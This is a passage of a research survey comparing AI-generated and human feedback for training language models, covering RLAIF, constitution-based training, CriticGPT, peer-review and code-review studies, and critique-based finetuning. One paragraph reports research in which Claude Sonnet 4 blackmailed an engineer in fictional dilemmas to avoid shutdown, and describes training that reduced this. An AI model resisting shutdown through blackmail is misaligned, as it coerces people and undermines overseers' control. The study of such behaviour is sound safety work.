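Human raters judged the finished policies. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. The adjusted figures estimate what the results would have been with answers of equal length.

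| Measure | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was significant. Summary length accounted for over half of each policy's advantage over the baseline, but hardly affected the comparison between the two.

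Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. They based these estimates on 2023 list prices, using GPT-4's price as a proxy for the model's, and left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling system.

The two policies performed about equally even though AI labels produced less accurate reward models. The reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human preferences between summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. For helpful answers, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. This supports the theoretical result that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best one for reinforcement learning, and means that agreement with people is an imperfect way to judge an AI labeller.

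The team also tried having PaLM 2 XS score each summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model at all. The reward was the average score, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy whose reward model was trained on PaLM 2 XS's comparisons. This may be because a scorer that was never trained on the policy's early outputs can't become outdated as the policy changes. But in Ye and Benton's experiments with stories, an untrained judge recovered little of the possible gain.

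People contributed slightly to the AI labels, because Lee and colleagues chose the labelling prompt for each task by checking its labels against human ones on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons. Otherwise, RLAIF nearly meets the strictest standard, since PaLM 2 L had gone through instruction finetuning but not RLHF.

The 2023 argument compared ILF that could use a model's critiques with RLHF that still needed people to make comparisons. But a developer who trusts a model's judgement enough to train on its critiques can also train on its comparisons. Neither method then needs much human feedback, so premise 3 gives ILF no particular advantage. To have one, ILF would need to produce better models from the same AI judgement. Lee and colleagues' results don't help to settle whether it does, because none of their policies learned from refinements.

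### Is it the feedback or the stronger model?

A model strong enough to judge a small model's answers can usually write better answers itself. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines whether finetuning the small model on the stronger model's answers works as well as training it on the stronger model's judgments.

Developers at the time usually finetuned an open model on answers from GPT-3.5, then had GPT-4 compare answers and trained the model on its choices. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this method with several open models, using GPT-3.5's answers for 10% of the prompts and GPT-4's comparisons for the rest. Training on the comparisons generally raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points over finetuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But models finetuned only on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as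 well or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the initial answers, the comparisons added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

The test should have favoured AI feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, made the comparisons and graded the finished policies, so the policies had trained directly on the grader's preferences.

A toy problem suggests why imitation still worked better. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A weak student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and a strong teacher's around the 80th. Training on comparisons of the student's answers shifts it towards the better ones, but very few are as good as the teacher's, so training has few answers of that quality to reinforce. Imitating the teacher takes the student directly to the 80th percentile. If the student already produced some answers above that level,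 comparisons could take it past the teacher.

Sharma and colleagues cautioned against applying their result to human feedback. People find it much easier to compare two good answers than to write one, but comparing can take a model more computation than writing because it has to read both answers. They also thought AI feedback could still be useful for safety, or when the policy's answers varied enough to include very good ones.

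The same problem affects tests of feedback-based finetuning. If a strong model criticises and rewrites a weak model's answers, and the weak model improves after finetuning on the rewrites, the critiques may have contributed little to the gain. To find out, researchers would need to finetune another copy of the weak model on answers that the strong model wrote from scratch. The ILF team ran a version of this control when it finetuned on FeedME's initial summaries.

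### Constitutions without critiques

Anthropic previously used 16 short principles. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move from a list of rules to a document meant to teach the model how to think. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, the constitution is 20,000 words long and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

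Other researchers have used a constitution without critiques. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave a strong model a list of about ten statements describing a personality and had it answer prompts in character. They trained smaller models to prefer those answers to their own, then finetuned them on 12,000 texts in which the models described themselves or talked to a copy of themselves. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons to a model on synthetic documents consistent with a constitution. The add-ons made models harder to trick into harmful behaviour, although the documents contained no harmful requests.

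Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, the researchers trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. After ordinary chat training, the model blackmailed in 19% of trials, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. In separate tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Producing the documents did not involve comparing or criticising any of the model's outputs.

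Another experiment did involve revision. The team built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 invents a user's request for help, then reviews and improves it.
2. Claude writes an answer, under an instruction that encourages it to follow the constitution.
3. Claude reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible.
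4. The team finetunes on the rewritten answers.

Training on this set reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma from 22% to about 1%. Without the rewriting in step 3, the rate fell only to 19%. Leaving out the improvements to the users' requests made no clear difference.

That is far stronger evidence for stage one's basic idea than Anthropic had in 2022. The rewriting accounted for almost all the difference, and Sharma and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply, because the model that wrote the answers was no stronger than the model that learned from them. The test also differed a good deal from the training data, because it put the model in the dilemma instead of the user.

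The team had also tried training on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude behaved well in dilemmas much like those in the test, but this lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse than selecting them with a prompted judge. The team thought this was because the reward model wasn't a reliable guide to good behaviour in such situations. Training on transcripts in which Claude also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data lowered it to about 1%. The advice conversations achieved the same result with a 28th of the data.

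However, Kutasov and colleagues tested whether rewriting an answer helps, not whether writing a critique first adds anything. Step 3 combined the review and the rewrite, and it also showed the model the text of the constitution. Any of these could have produced the improvement. The 2022 finding that large models revise about equally well without a critique is compatible with each of these explanations. Finetuning one model on critiqued rewrites and another on direct rewrites would separate the effect of the critique from that of the rewrite, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report that experiment.

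The paper also acknowledges that it measured success mostly on Anthropic's own tests, and it describes these methods as an addition to good reinforcement learning rather than a substitute for it. The human effort went into writing the constitution and designing the procedure, and this work doesn't grow with the number of outputs. The paper doesn't report how many hours the work took, so its results can't show how much human effort the method saves compared with RLHF.

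## Whether model-written critiques match those of people

Many of the model-written critiques in Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiments were inaccurate or overstated, but people write bad critiques too. Premise 4 requires only that a model's critiques be about as good for training as the ones developers would otherwise pay people to write. Several teams have compared model and human critiques since 2022, and the results depend on which people they chose and what they counted as a good critique.

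### What makes a critique good

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ask readers to imagine two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other makes two minor complaints. An invented example shows why it is hard to say which is better. This function should return the average of a list of ratings:

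```python
def average(ratings):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(ratings)):
        total += ratings[i]
    return total / len(ratings)
```

Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so the loop skips the first rating. For ratings of 4, 5 and 3, the function returns 2.67 instead of 4. It also crashes if the list is empty.

- **Critique A:** "The loop starts at 1, so it leaves out the first rating. Start it at 0. The division will also throw away the decimals."
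- **Critique B:** "The name `i` is uninformative. The function has no comment explaining what it does."

Critique A is wrong about the decimals, which Python keeps.

| Property | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (how many of its claims are true) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Coverage (how many of the serious flaws it finds) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Severity of the worst flaw it finds | Wrong results | Poor style |
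| Specificity | Gives the faulty line and the fix | Second complaint would fit most short functions |
| Usefulness for revision | Corrects the average | Leaves the average wrong |

Critique B is better only on validity. For feedback-based finetuning, A is clearly the better critique, because a model that follows it will write a function that returns the right average. A's false claim does little harm here, since guarding against lost decimals changes nothing. If A had claimed that the function should divide by one less than the number of ratings, a model following it would have added a new bug.

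Critiques with greater coverage tend to be less valid. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain trivial or invented claims. Their raters therefore scored these properties separately, then gave each critique an overall rating.

Some researchers combine validity and coverage into one number by comparing a model's critique with a human one. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 turned each human critique into a checklist of $h$ points, split the model's critique into $a$ claims, and matched the two lists. With $M$ matches, the score is

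$$F1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}$$

If the human checklist contains both serious bugs in the example, critique A scores 0.5, because it makes two claims and matches one of the two points on the checklist. But people miss things. If the human reviewer had missed the crash, a model's critique that found both bugs and said nothing else would score only 0.67. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared model and human critiques of photographs and concluded that similarity to a human critique is a poor proxy for quality. Its four model judges agreed about how similar two critiques were, but not about which was more useful. Better evidence comes from human ratings and from testing whether critiques find flaws that researchers already know about.

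### Worse critiques that still helped people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues finetuned a model on contractors' critiques of short summaries. Each summary answered a request about a text, such as a request to describe a story's setting. One summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

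Contractors rated the model's critiques as less helpful than those written by people. The human critiques had some advantage because the test used only summaries in which a person had already found a flaw, but the difference was substantial.

The team then tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. Contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but contractors also found more major and critical ones. In summaries written by the model, they found at least one flaw 54% of the time without critiques and 78% of the time with them.

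Contractors may have listed more flaws with the model's help because they accepted criticisms that sounded plausible but were wrong. To check, the researchers had some contractors write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Other contractors found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the criticisms from unassisted contractors to be valid, and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were nearly as likely to be valid as the rest.

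The model's critiques could help despite being worse on average because contractors received several and could ignore the bad ones. Checking whether a summary omits the video game is easier than noticing the omission. In ILF with a critic, nobody discards the bad critiques unless developers add another model to do it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for giving human commenters a critic than for replacing them with one.

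When working alone, the contractors missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws, even though they had no time limit and the task took them around ten minutes at most.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

A model may recognize that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three abilities: generating answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and writing critiques. To put all three on the same scale, they had the model write two answers and measured the quality of the one each method chose.

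Suppose that half of a model's summaries are good, which gives the generator a score of 50%. If the model writes two summaries, both will be good in 25% of cases and both bad in another 25%, so choosing between them matters only in the remaining 50%. The success rates below are invented.

- **Discriminator:** The model estimates the probability that each summary has a flaw, and the summary with the lower probability wins. If this picks the good summary in 80% of the mixed pairs, the winner is good 25% + (0.8 × 50%) = 65% of the time.
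- **Critic:** The model writes a critique of each summary. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the summary with the less severe flaw wins. If the critiques expose the bad summary in 40% of the mixed pairs and the person guesses in the rest, the choice is right 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. The winner is then good 25% + (0.7 × 50%) = 60% of the time.

The discriminator beats the generator by 15 points, and the critic beats the generator by 10. The 5-point gap between the discriminator and the critic comes from bad summaries that the model scored as worse without writing a critique that would convince a person.

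In the real experiment, the discriminator beat the critic on summaries, and the gap didn't shrink as models got larger. Showing people eight critiques of each summary instead of one helped, but the critic still seemed to fall short. On artificial tasks, the discriminator was better at logic puzzles, while the critic was better at adding six-digit numbers and at reading comprehension. The critic may have won on those two tasks because a program that knew the right answers checked its critiques, and the discriminator had no such help.

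Some of the gap comes from something other than flaws the model could have described. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might associate a contractor's writing style with frequent mistakes. That would help it choose between summaries even when it had no flaw to point out.

The gap is a point in favour of RLAIF, because RLAIF uses the model's ability to discriminate, whereas ILF with a critic can use only what the model writes in its critiques.

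McAleese and colleagues looked for the gap again in 2024, using code and much stronger models. They trained discriminators to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. At least for code, critiques can contain information that a discriminator's score leaves out.

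### CriticGPT

The critic in that work was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Training went as follows:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
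3. The contractor rates four critiques of the program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score highly.

For most of the results, the team also ran a search each time CriticGPT reviewed a program. The search generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest sum of its reward model score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms.

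Planting the bugs gave raters something definite to check. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers that had no known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better. A critic trained without any planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT was trained with RLHF, so ILF with this critic would fail the strictest standard for replacing RLHF. Contractors compared critiques instead of programs, but the reward modelling and reinforcement learning were the same as in ordinary RLHF. The critic could also over-optimise against its reward model by writing critiques that impress raters more than they help.

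On planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on, raters preferred the models' critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs. The fairer test used naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's output. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these to human ones 62.8% of the time, even though a contractor had already caught every one of the bugs during normal labelling.

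CriticGPT produced fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than ChatGPT, but many more than the human reviewers. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a particular folder. CriticGPT correctly points out that the function's check would also accept files in another folder whose name starts the same way. It then complains that the function opens files only for reading, although the user never asked to write to them.

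The team also gave human reviewers drafts by CriticGPT to edit. The reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the unaided human ones. Raters preferred the edited reviews to unaided human reviews 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's unedited reviews.

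CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted code bugs, but it also found some real errors outside code. The researchers ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to programming. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

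The critic was less useful on hard problems. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The team suspected this was because they had sampled many ChatGPT solutions to find correct ones but only one critique of each.

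### Who the human reviewers were

The human reviewers in the CriticGPT experiments came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and turn down tasks, though they turned down only 4%. The median review took about 50 minutes.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews to see why they had lost. The main reason was that people made fewer comments. In the part of the training data that contained both kinds of critique, human critiques averaged 126 tokens and model critiques 310. The second was that some contractors didn't know the field or the Python library involved, and the third was that some bugs were very hard to find. The researchers thought some people could surely outperform the models of the time.

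These contractors are the right comparison for deciding whether a critic can replace human feedback in training, because they would otherwise have written that feedback, though better reviewers would have been a harder test of CriticGPT. At 50 minutes each, 5,000 reviews would take more than 4,000 hours. That is nearly twice as long as they would take at 27 minutes each, the time for a critique and repair in the ILF team's code experiment.

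### Benchmarks for critics

Researchers can't hire reviewers every time a new model comes out, so they have built automatic tests, which mostly measure one property at a time. ProcessBench tests whether a critic can find where a solution goes wrong, and the better of two critics in *RefCritic* (2025) averaged 77 on it. *RealCritic* (2025) measures how useful a critique is for revision by having the model criticise a solution and then correct it, and checking whether the new answer is right. But because the same model does both, one that is good at solving the problem could do well even if its critique were useless.

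*RefineBench* (2025) describes another benchmark, CriticEval, as having separate tests for giving feedback, comparing answers, refining them and judging other critiques. The scores on these tests don't show how well a person would do.

*MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, gives each reference critique a score of 8, which is meant to represent the human level. GPT-4.1 then scores the model's critique relative to the reference. However, GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher scores, so a model could pass the human level partly by writing more.

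### Code review in real projects

Open-source projects provide a different test, because developers decide whether to act on a comment. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, up to November 2025. The reviewers were people and AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit, and both could propose replacement code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the replacements that people proposed and 16.6% of those from agents.

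The agents made far more suggestions, though, at 88,011 against 25,673 from people. Multiplying by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. Developers rejected or ignored more than six times as many suggestions from agents as from people. For defects alone, agents contributed around 5,500 adopted suggestions and people about 330, but this comparison exaggerates the agents' lead because it leaves out defects that a reviewer described in words without proposing new code.

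Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality. Developers may skip an agent's comment without reading it, or accept a colleague's suggestion because the colleague has to approve the change. Among adopted suggestions, those from agents increased the size and complexity of the code more than those from people did.

When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. By contrast, more than 95% of the agents' comments reported defects or suggested improvements. A reviewer's question can expose a misunderstanding about what the code is for, but a refinement model couldn't do much with it unless someone supplied the answer.

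A comparison of acceptance rates is less informative. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects accepted 45.2% of proposed changes reviewed only by agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people, and concluded that agents can't replace human reviewers. But the changes that no person reviewed may have been unpromising from the start, and a reviewer who finds a serious flaw should make acceptance less likely.

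### Scientific papers

The most careful recent comparison concerns peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the reviews the journals had commissioned. Three models reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to any code and supplementary files. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms, judging in turn whether each was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

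| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Full marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms earned full marks. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human reviewer on that measure.

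The researchers limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues call this a stricter bar for the models, but the limit may also have helped them by giving them good reason to leave out minor criticisms. It certainly affected coverage. Counting every rating, the scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 times to criticisms by GPT-5.2. When they compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 48.6% of papers.

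The models often found things that people had missed. About a quarter of their criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. A measure based on similarity to human critiques would have counted even the correct ones as errors.

Two criticisms of the same paper by different models made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Three models together covered only 46% of the points that people raised. This overlap is a drawback for training, because a second model may catch little of what the first one misses. The models' most common mistakes were misunderstanding the conventions of a subfield, losing track of material in long papers, and exaggerating minor problems.

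### Student work

Several studies have compared teachers' critiques with a model's. In Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 gave feedback on 90 student explanations of what a piece of code does. Three researchers scored the feedback out of 10 without knowing its source. The model averaged 8.50. Two assistants scored higher, with the best averaging 9.63, and seven scored lower, with the lowest averaging 5.97. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its feedback scoring 8 or more, compared with 62% for the assistants.

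These scores don't transfer directly to feedback-based finetuning, because a fifth of the marks were for not giving away the answer. Withholding the answer may help a student learn, but a refinement model works better when the feedback specifies exactly what to change.

In Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026), *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, students saw three unlabelled pieces of feedback on their technical writing and chose their favourite. In an introductory programming course, 54.5% of 176 students chose the feedback from Llama 3.1 8B, 30.1% chose GPT-4's and 15.3% chose the human feedback. In an operating systems course, 61% of 80 students chose Llama's. But in a small writing course, all seven students who took part preferred the instructor's.

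Surprisingly, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat GPT-4, perhaps because the operating systems students rewarded clear presentation more than insight. They rated Llama's feedback significantly higher for readability, actionability and overall quality, but not for specificity or helpfulness. The human graders in the introductory course also had tight deadlines, so their comments were short.

People can rate feedback highly even when it is inaccurate. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Balse and colleagues in which teaching assistants ranked explanations of bugs in students' programs. GPT-3.5's explanations ranked about as high as the best assistant's, although half of them contained at least one false statement. Using a model as the judge creates another problem, because o1 scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did and scored the assistants' feedback lower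 than the researchers did.

### Where models match people

Models now match or beat many of the people who are paid to write feedback, but usually not on every property.

| Study | People | Where models did better | Where people did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors reviewing short programs | Bugs caught, overall preference | Fewer false alarms |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reviewers on open-source projects | Number of suggested fixes for defects that developers adopted | Share of suggestions adopted |
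| Kim and colleagues | Best journal reviewer of each paper | Significance; share of criticisms with full marks (GPT-5.2) | Correctness, number of criticisms with full marks, variety |
| Chen and colleagues | Nine teaching assistants | Consistency, average score against seven of the nine | Average score of the best two |
| Liu and colleagues | Teaching assistants in large courses, one instructor in a small course | Students' preference in the large courses | Students' preference in the small course |

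These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the results probably understate how well current models can critique. The ILF team hired annotators to write its comments, and they resemble OpenAI's contractors more than journal reviewers. If model critiques need to match what such annotators would write, models had reached that level for short programs by 2024.

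However, the models' weaknesses may matter more in training than in these tests. A programmer can ignore a false alarm, but a refinement model may act on it, and a policy trained on thousands of such revisions could learn to guard against problems that don't exist. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but the peer review results suggest that their criticisms vary more from person to person, so a policy may be less likely to learn any particular error. McAleese and colleagues raised a similar concern that critics that help human labellers could introduce consistent biases into the labels. They thought the ideal test would be to compare models trained with and without the critic's help, but it was too expensive to run.

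## Whether better critiques produce better trained models

Since 2023, several teams have trained models on critiques and measured the results, which is practical when the models are small and a program can check the tasks. These experiments measure the trained model's performance rather than reviewers' ratings of the critiques.

People would highly rate a critique pointing out that a summary of the flatmate post leaves out the request for advice. But the critique improves the trained model only if the refinement model adds the request, would not have added it without being told, and writes a summary that teaches the policy to include such requests in other summaries. Any of these can fail. In the 2023 summarisation study, human comments made refinements much more likely to fix the main flaw, yet raters liked the refinements only slightly better. Conversely, a curt critique such as "check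 where the loop starts" might get a low rating from people but still be all that a strong refinement model needs.

### Human and model feedback on the same programming tasks

In the most direct comparison, the ILF team's code experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one model on human feedback and others on feedback from InstructGPT. They used CodeGen-Mono, an open code model with 6.1 billion parameters. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners, each with three unit tests. The team sampled 30 programs for every task and found about 321 tasks on which all 30 failed.

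For these tasks, hired annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong, and repaired it with as few edits as possible. One program was supposed to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but it added the three lowest numbers of any kind. The annotator pointed this out and wrote that the code should ignore zero and negative numbers.

Training then went as follows:

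1. The team finetuned a copy of CodeGen-Mono on 44 failed programs with their human feedback and repairs. This copy became the refinement model.
2. The refinement model received human feedback on failed programs from 128 other tasks and wrote 30 refinements of each. On 78 of the tasks, at least one refinement passed the tests.
3. The team finetuned the original CodeGen-Mono on one passing refinement for each of those 78 tasks, with only the task description as the prompt.

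For comparison, InstructGPT wrote both the feedback and the refinements, with either one or two worked examples in its prompt. The team also trained CodeGen-Mono on the annotators' own repairs and on MBPP's reference solutions. They tested every model on 100 other tasks.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Refinements from human feedback (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT feedback and refinements, one example | 19% | 55% |
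| InstructGPT feedback and refinements, two examples | 25% | 59% |
| Annotators' repairs | 33% | 68% |
| MBPP reference solutions | 22% | 63% |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs pass, the estimate for that task is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 3 passing programs out of 30, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 72%.

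Human feedback raised pass@1 by 10 points over the untrained model, while InstructGPT's feedback didn't raise it. With 100 test tasks, ILF's 3-point lead over the annotators' repairs could easily be noise. Its 11-point lead over the better InstructGPT version is less likely to be.

With more model feedback, pass rates rose modestly but stayed below those of ILF. The team drew 50, 100 and 200 tasks, had InstructGPT write feedback and refinements for them, and trained on the refinements that passed. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the 122 pieces of human feedback that ILF used, 44 for the refinement model and 78 for the final one. That count leaves out the 50 tasks on which people wrote feedback but no refinement passed, so people commented on 172 programs in total.

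### What was wrong with InstructGPT's feedback

To compare the two kinds of feedback, the team read 50 pieces of each and recorded which bugs each piece addressed. The word counts below cover the full datasets.

| | Human | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs addressed, on average | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Words, on average | 68.9 | 24.2 |
| Stated that no feedback was needed | 0% | 14% |
| Unrelated to the program's faults | 0% | 8% |
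| Concerned formatting | 36% | 14% |
| Concerned logic | 30% | 46% |

All of these programs had failed their tests, so InstructGPT was wrong whenever it wrote "Great job!" It also tended to restate the task instead of explaining what to fix.

Part of the contrast comes from how the team collected the data. They checked the human feedback by hand and discarded any that was incorrect, but they describe no such check for InstructGPT's feedback. A developer who paid for human feedback without vetting it would get somewhat worse feedback than the team used.

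CodeGen-Mono used the content of the feedback before any finetuning. The team gave it failed programs, each paired with feedback on either that program or a different one. At least one of ten refinements passed in 13.8% of cases with matching feedback and 4.0% with mismatched feedback.

But the finetuned refinement model produced a working program less often when the feedback covered more bugs. Programs with many bugs are harder to fix anyway, so the feedback may not be the cause. Still, a thorough critique that would please a human reviewer could be too much for a weak refinement model to act on, so the team suggested breaking feedback into steps.

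### Was it the feedback or the refinements?

InstructGPT wrote both the feedback and the refinements, so either could have caused the low pass rates, though there is good reason to suspect the refinements.

Both methods trained only on programs that had passed their tests, so a bad critique could only leave a task unsolved or change how the solution was written. InstructGPT also often wrote a correct refinement after giving incorrect feedback, which means it was solving the task without help from the feedback.

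The MBPP reference solutions are correct too, but training on them gave a pass@1 of 22%, below that of the untrained model. Chen and colleagues suspected that the solutions were too unlike the code CodeGen-Mono generates. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and found more high-perplexity programs among the reference solutions than among the ILF refinements or the annotators' repairs. The ILF refinements came from a copy of CodeGen-Mono finetuned only on minimal repairs, so they resembled CodeGen-Mono's own code. InstructGPT's refinements weren't part of this comparison. If they were as unlike CodeGen-Mono's code as the reference solutions were, training on them could have limited its performance however good the feedback was.

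The experiment shows that people working with a refinement model similar to the learner beat InstructGPT working alone. It is weaker evidence that human critiques were better for training, although 14% of InstructGPT's comments found nothing wrong with broken code, which is unlikely to have helped. Giving both kinds of feedback to the same refinement model would have settled the question.

The result is also old. The team expected the gap to narrow as models improved, and comparisons of critiques in later studies suggest it has. In the 2024 journal version, Chen and colleagues add that developers often don't need to train a refinement model, because prompting an off-the-shelf model is enough.

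### Refinement without a critique

Saunders and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when they had their summarisation model revise its own answers. Its critiques led to better revisions only once the team kept the best of several samples. Asking for an improved answer without a critique was a strong baseline.

Given this and Anthropic's finding that large models revised harmful answers about equally well without a critique, experiments need a control in which models revise without critiques and the revisions go through the same amount of selection.

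A critique adds the most when it contains something the refinement model lacks, such as an expert's knowledge, an error message, or the judgement of a much stronger model. The 2026 methods rely on such sources and also use a reward, usually from a program that checks the final answer, to limit the damage from misleading critiques.

### Learning from revisions that critiques made possible

Song and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). Their learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3-235B, a model about 29 times its size, wrote the critiques. In training, the learner answers a question, reads a critique of its answer and tries again. At test time, it gets one attempt and no critique.

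The standard method for comparison was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Song and colleagues applied GRPO to single attempts, and to two attempts with a critique in between. Training on two attempts teaches a model to use critiques, but doesn't necessarily teach it to answer well without them. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, the model trained on two attempts solved 63.6% of test puzzles after a critique but only 35.2% on the first attempt.

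RLTF adds a further training signal to two-attempt GRPO, in one of two forms. In self-distillation, the learner trains on its second answer as if it had written that answer in response to the question alone. Let $x_0$ be the question, $x_1$ the question together with the first answer and its critique, and $y_1$ the second answer. The update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[\left(R(x_0, y_1) - b\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\right]$$

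The gradient points in the direction that makes the second answer, $y_1$, more likely given only $x_0$. The bracketed factor before it sets the size and sign of the step, so $y_1$ becomes more likely if the reward $R$ exceeds the baseline $b$ and less likely if $R$ is below $b$.

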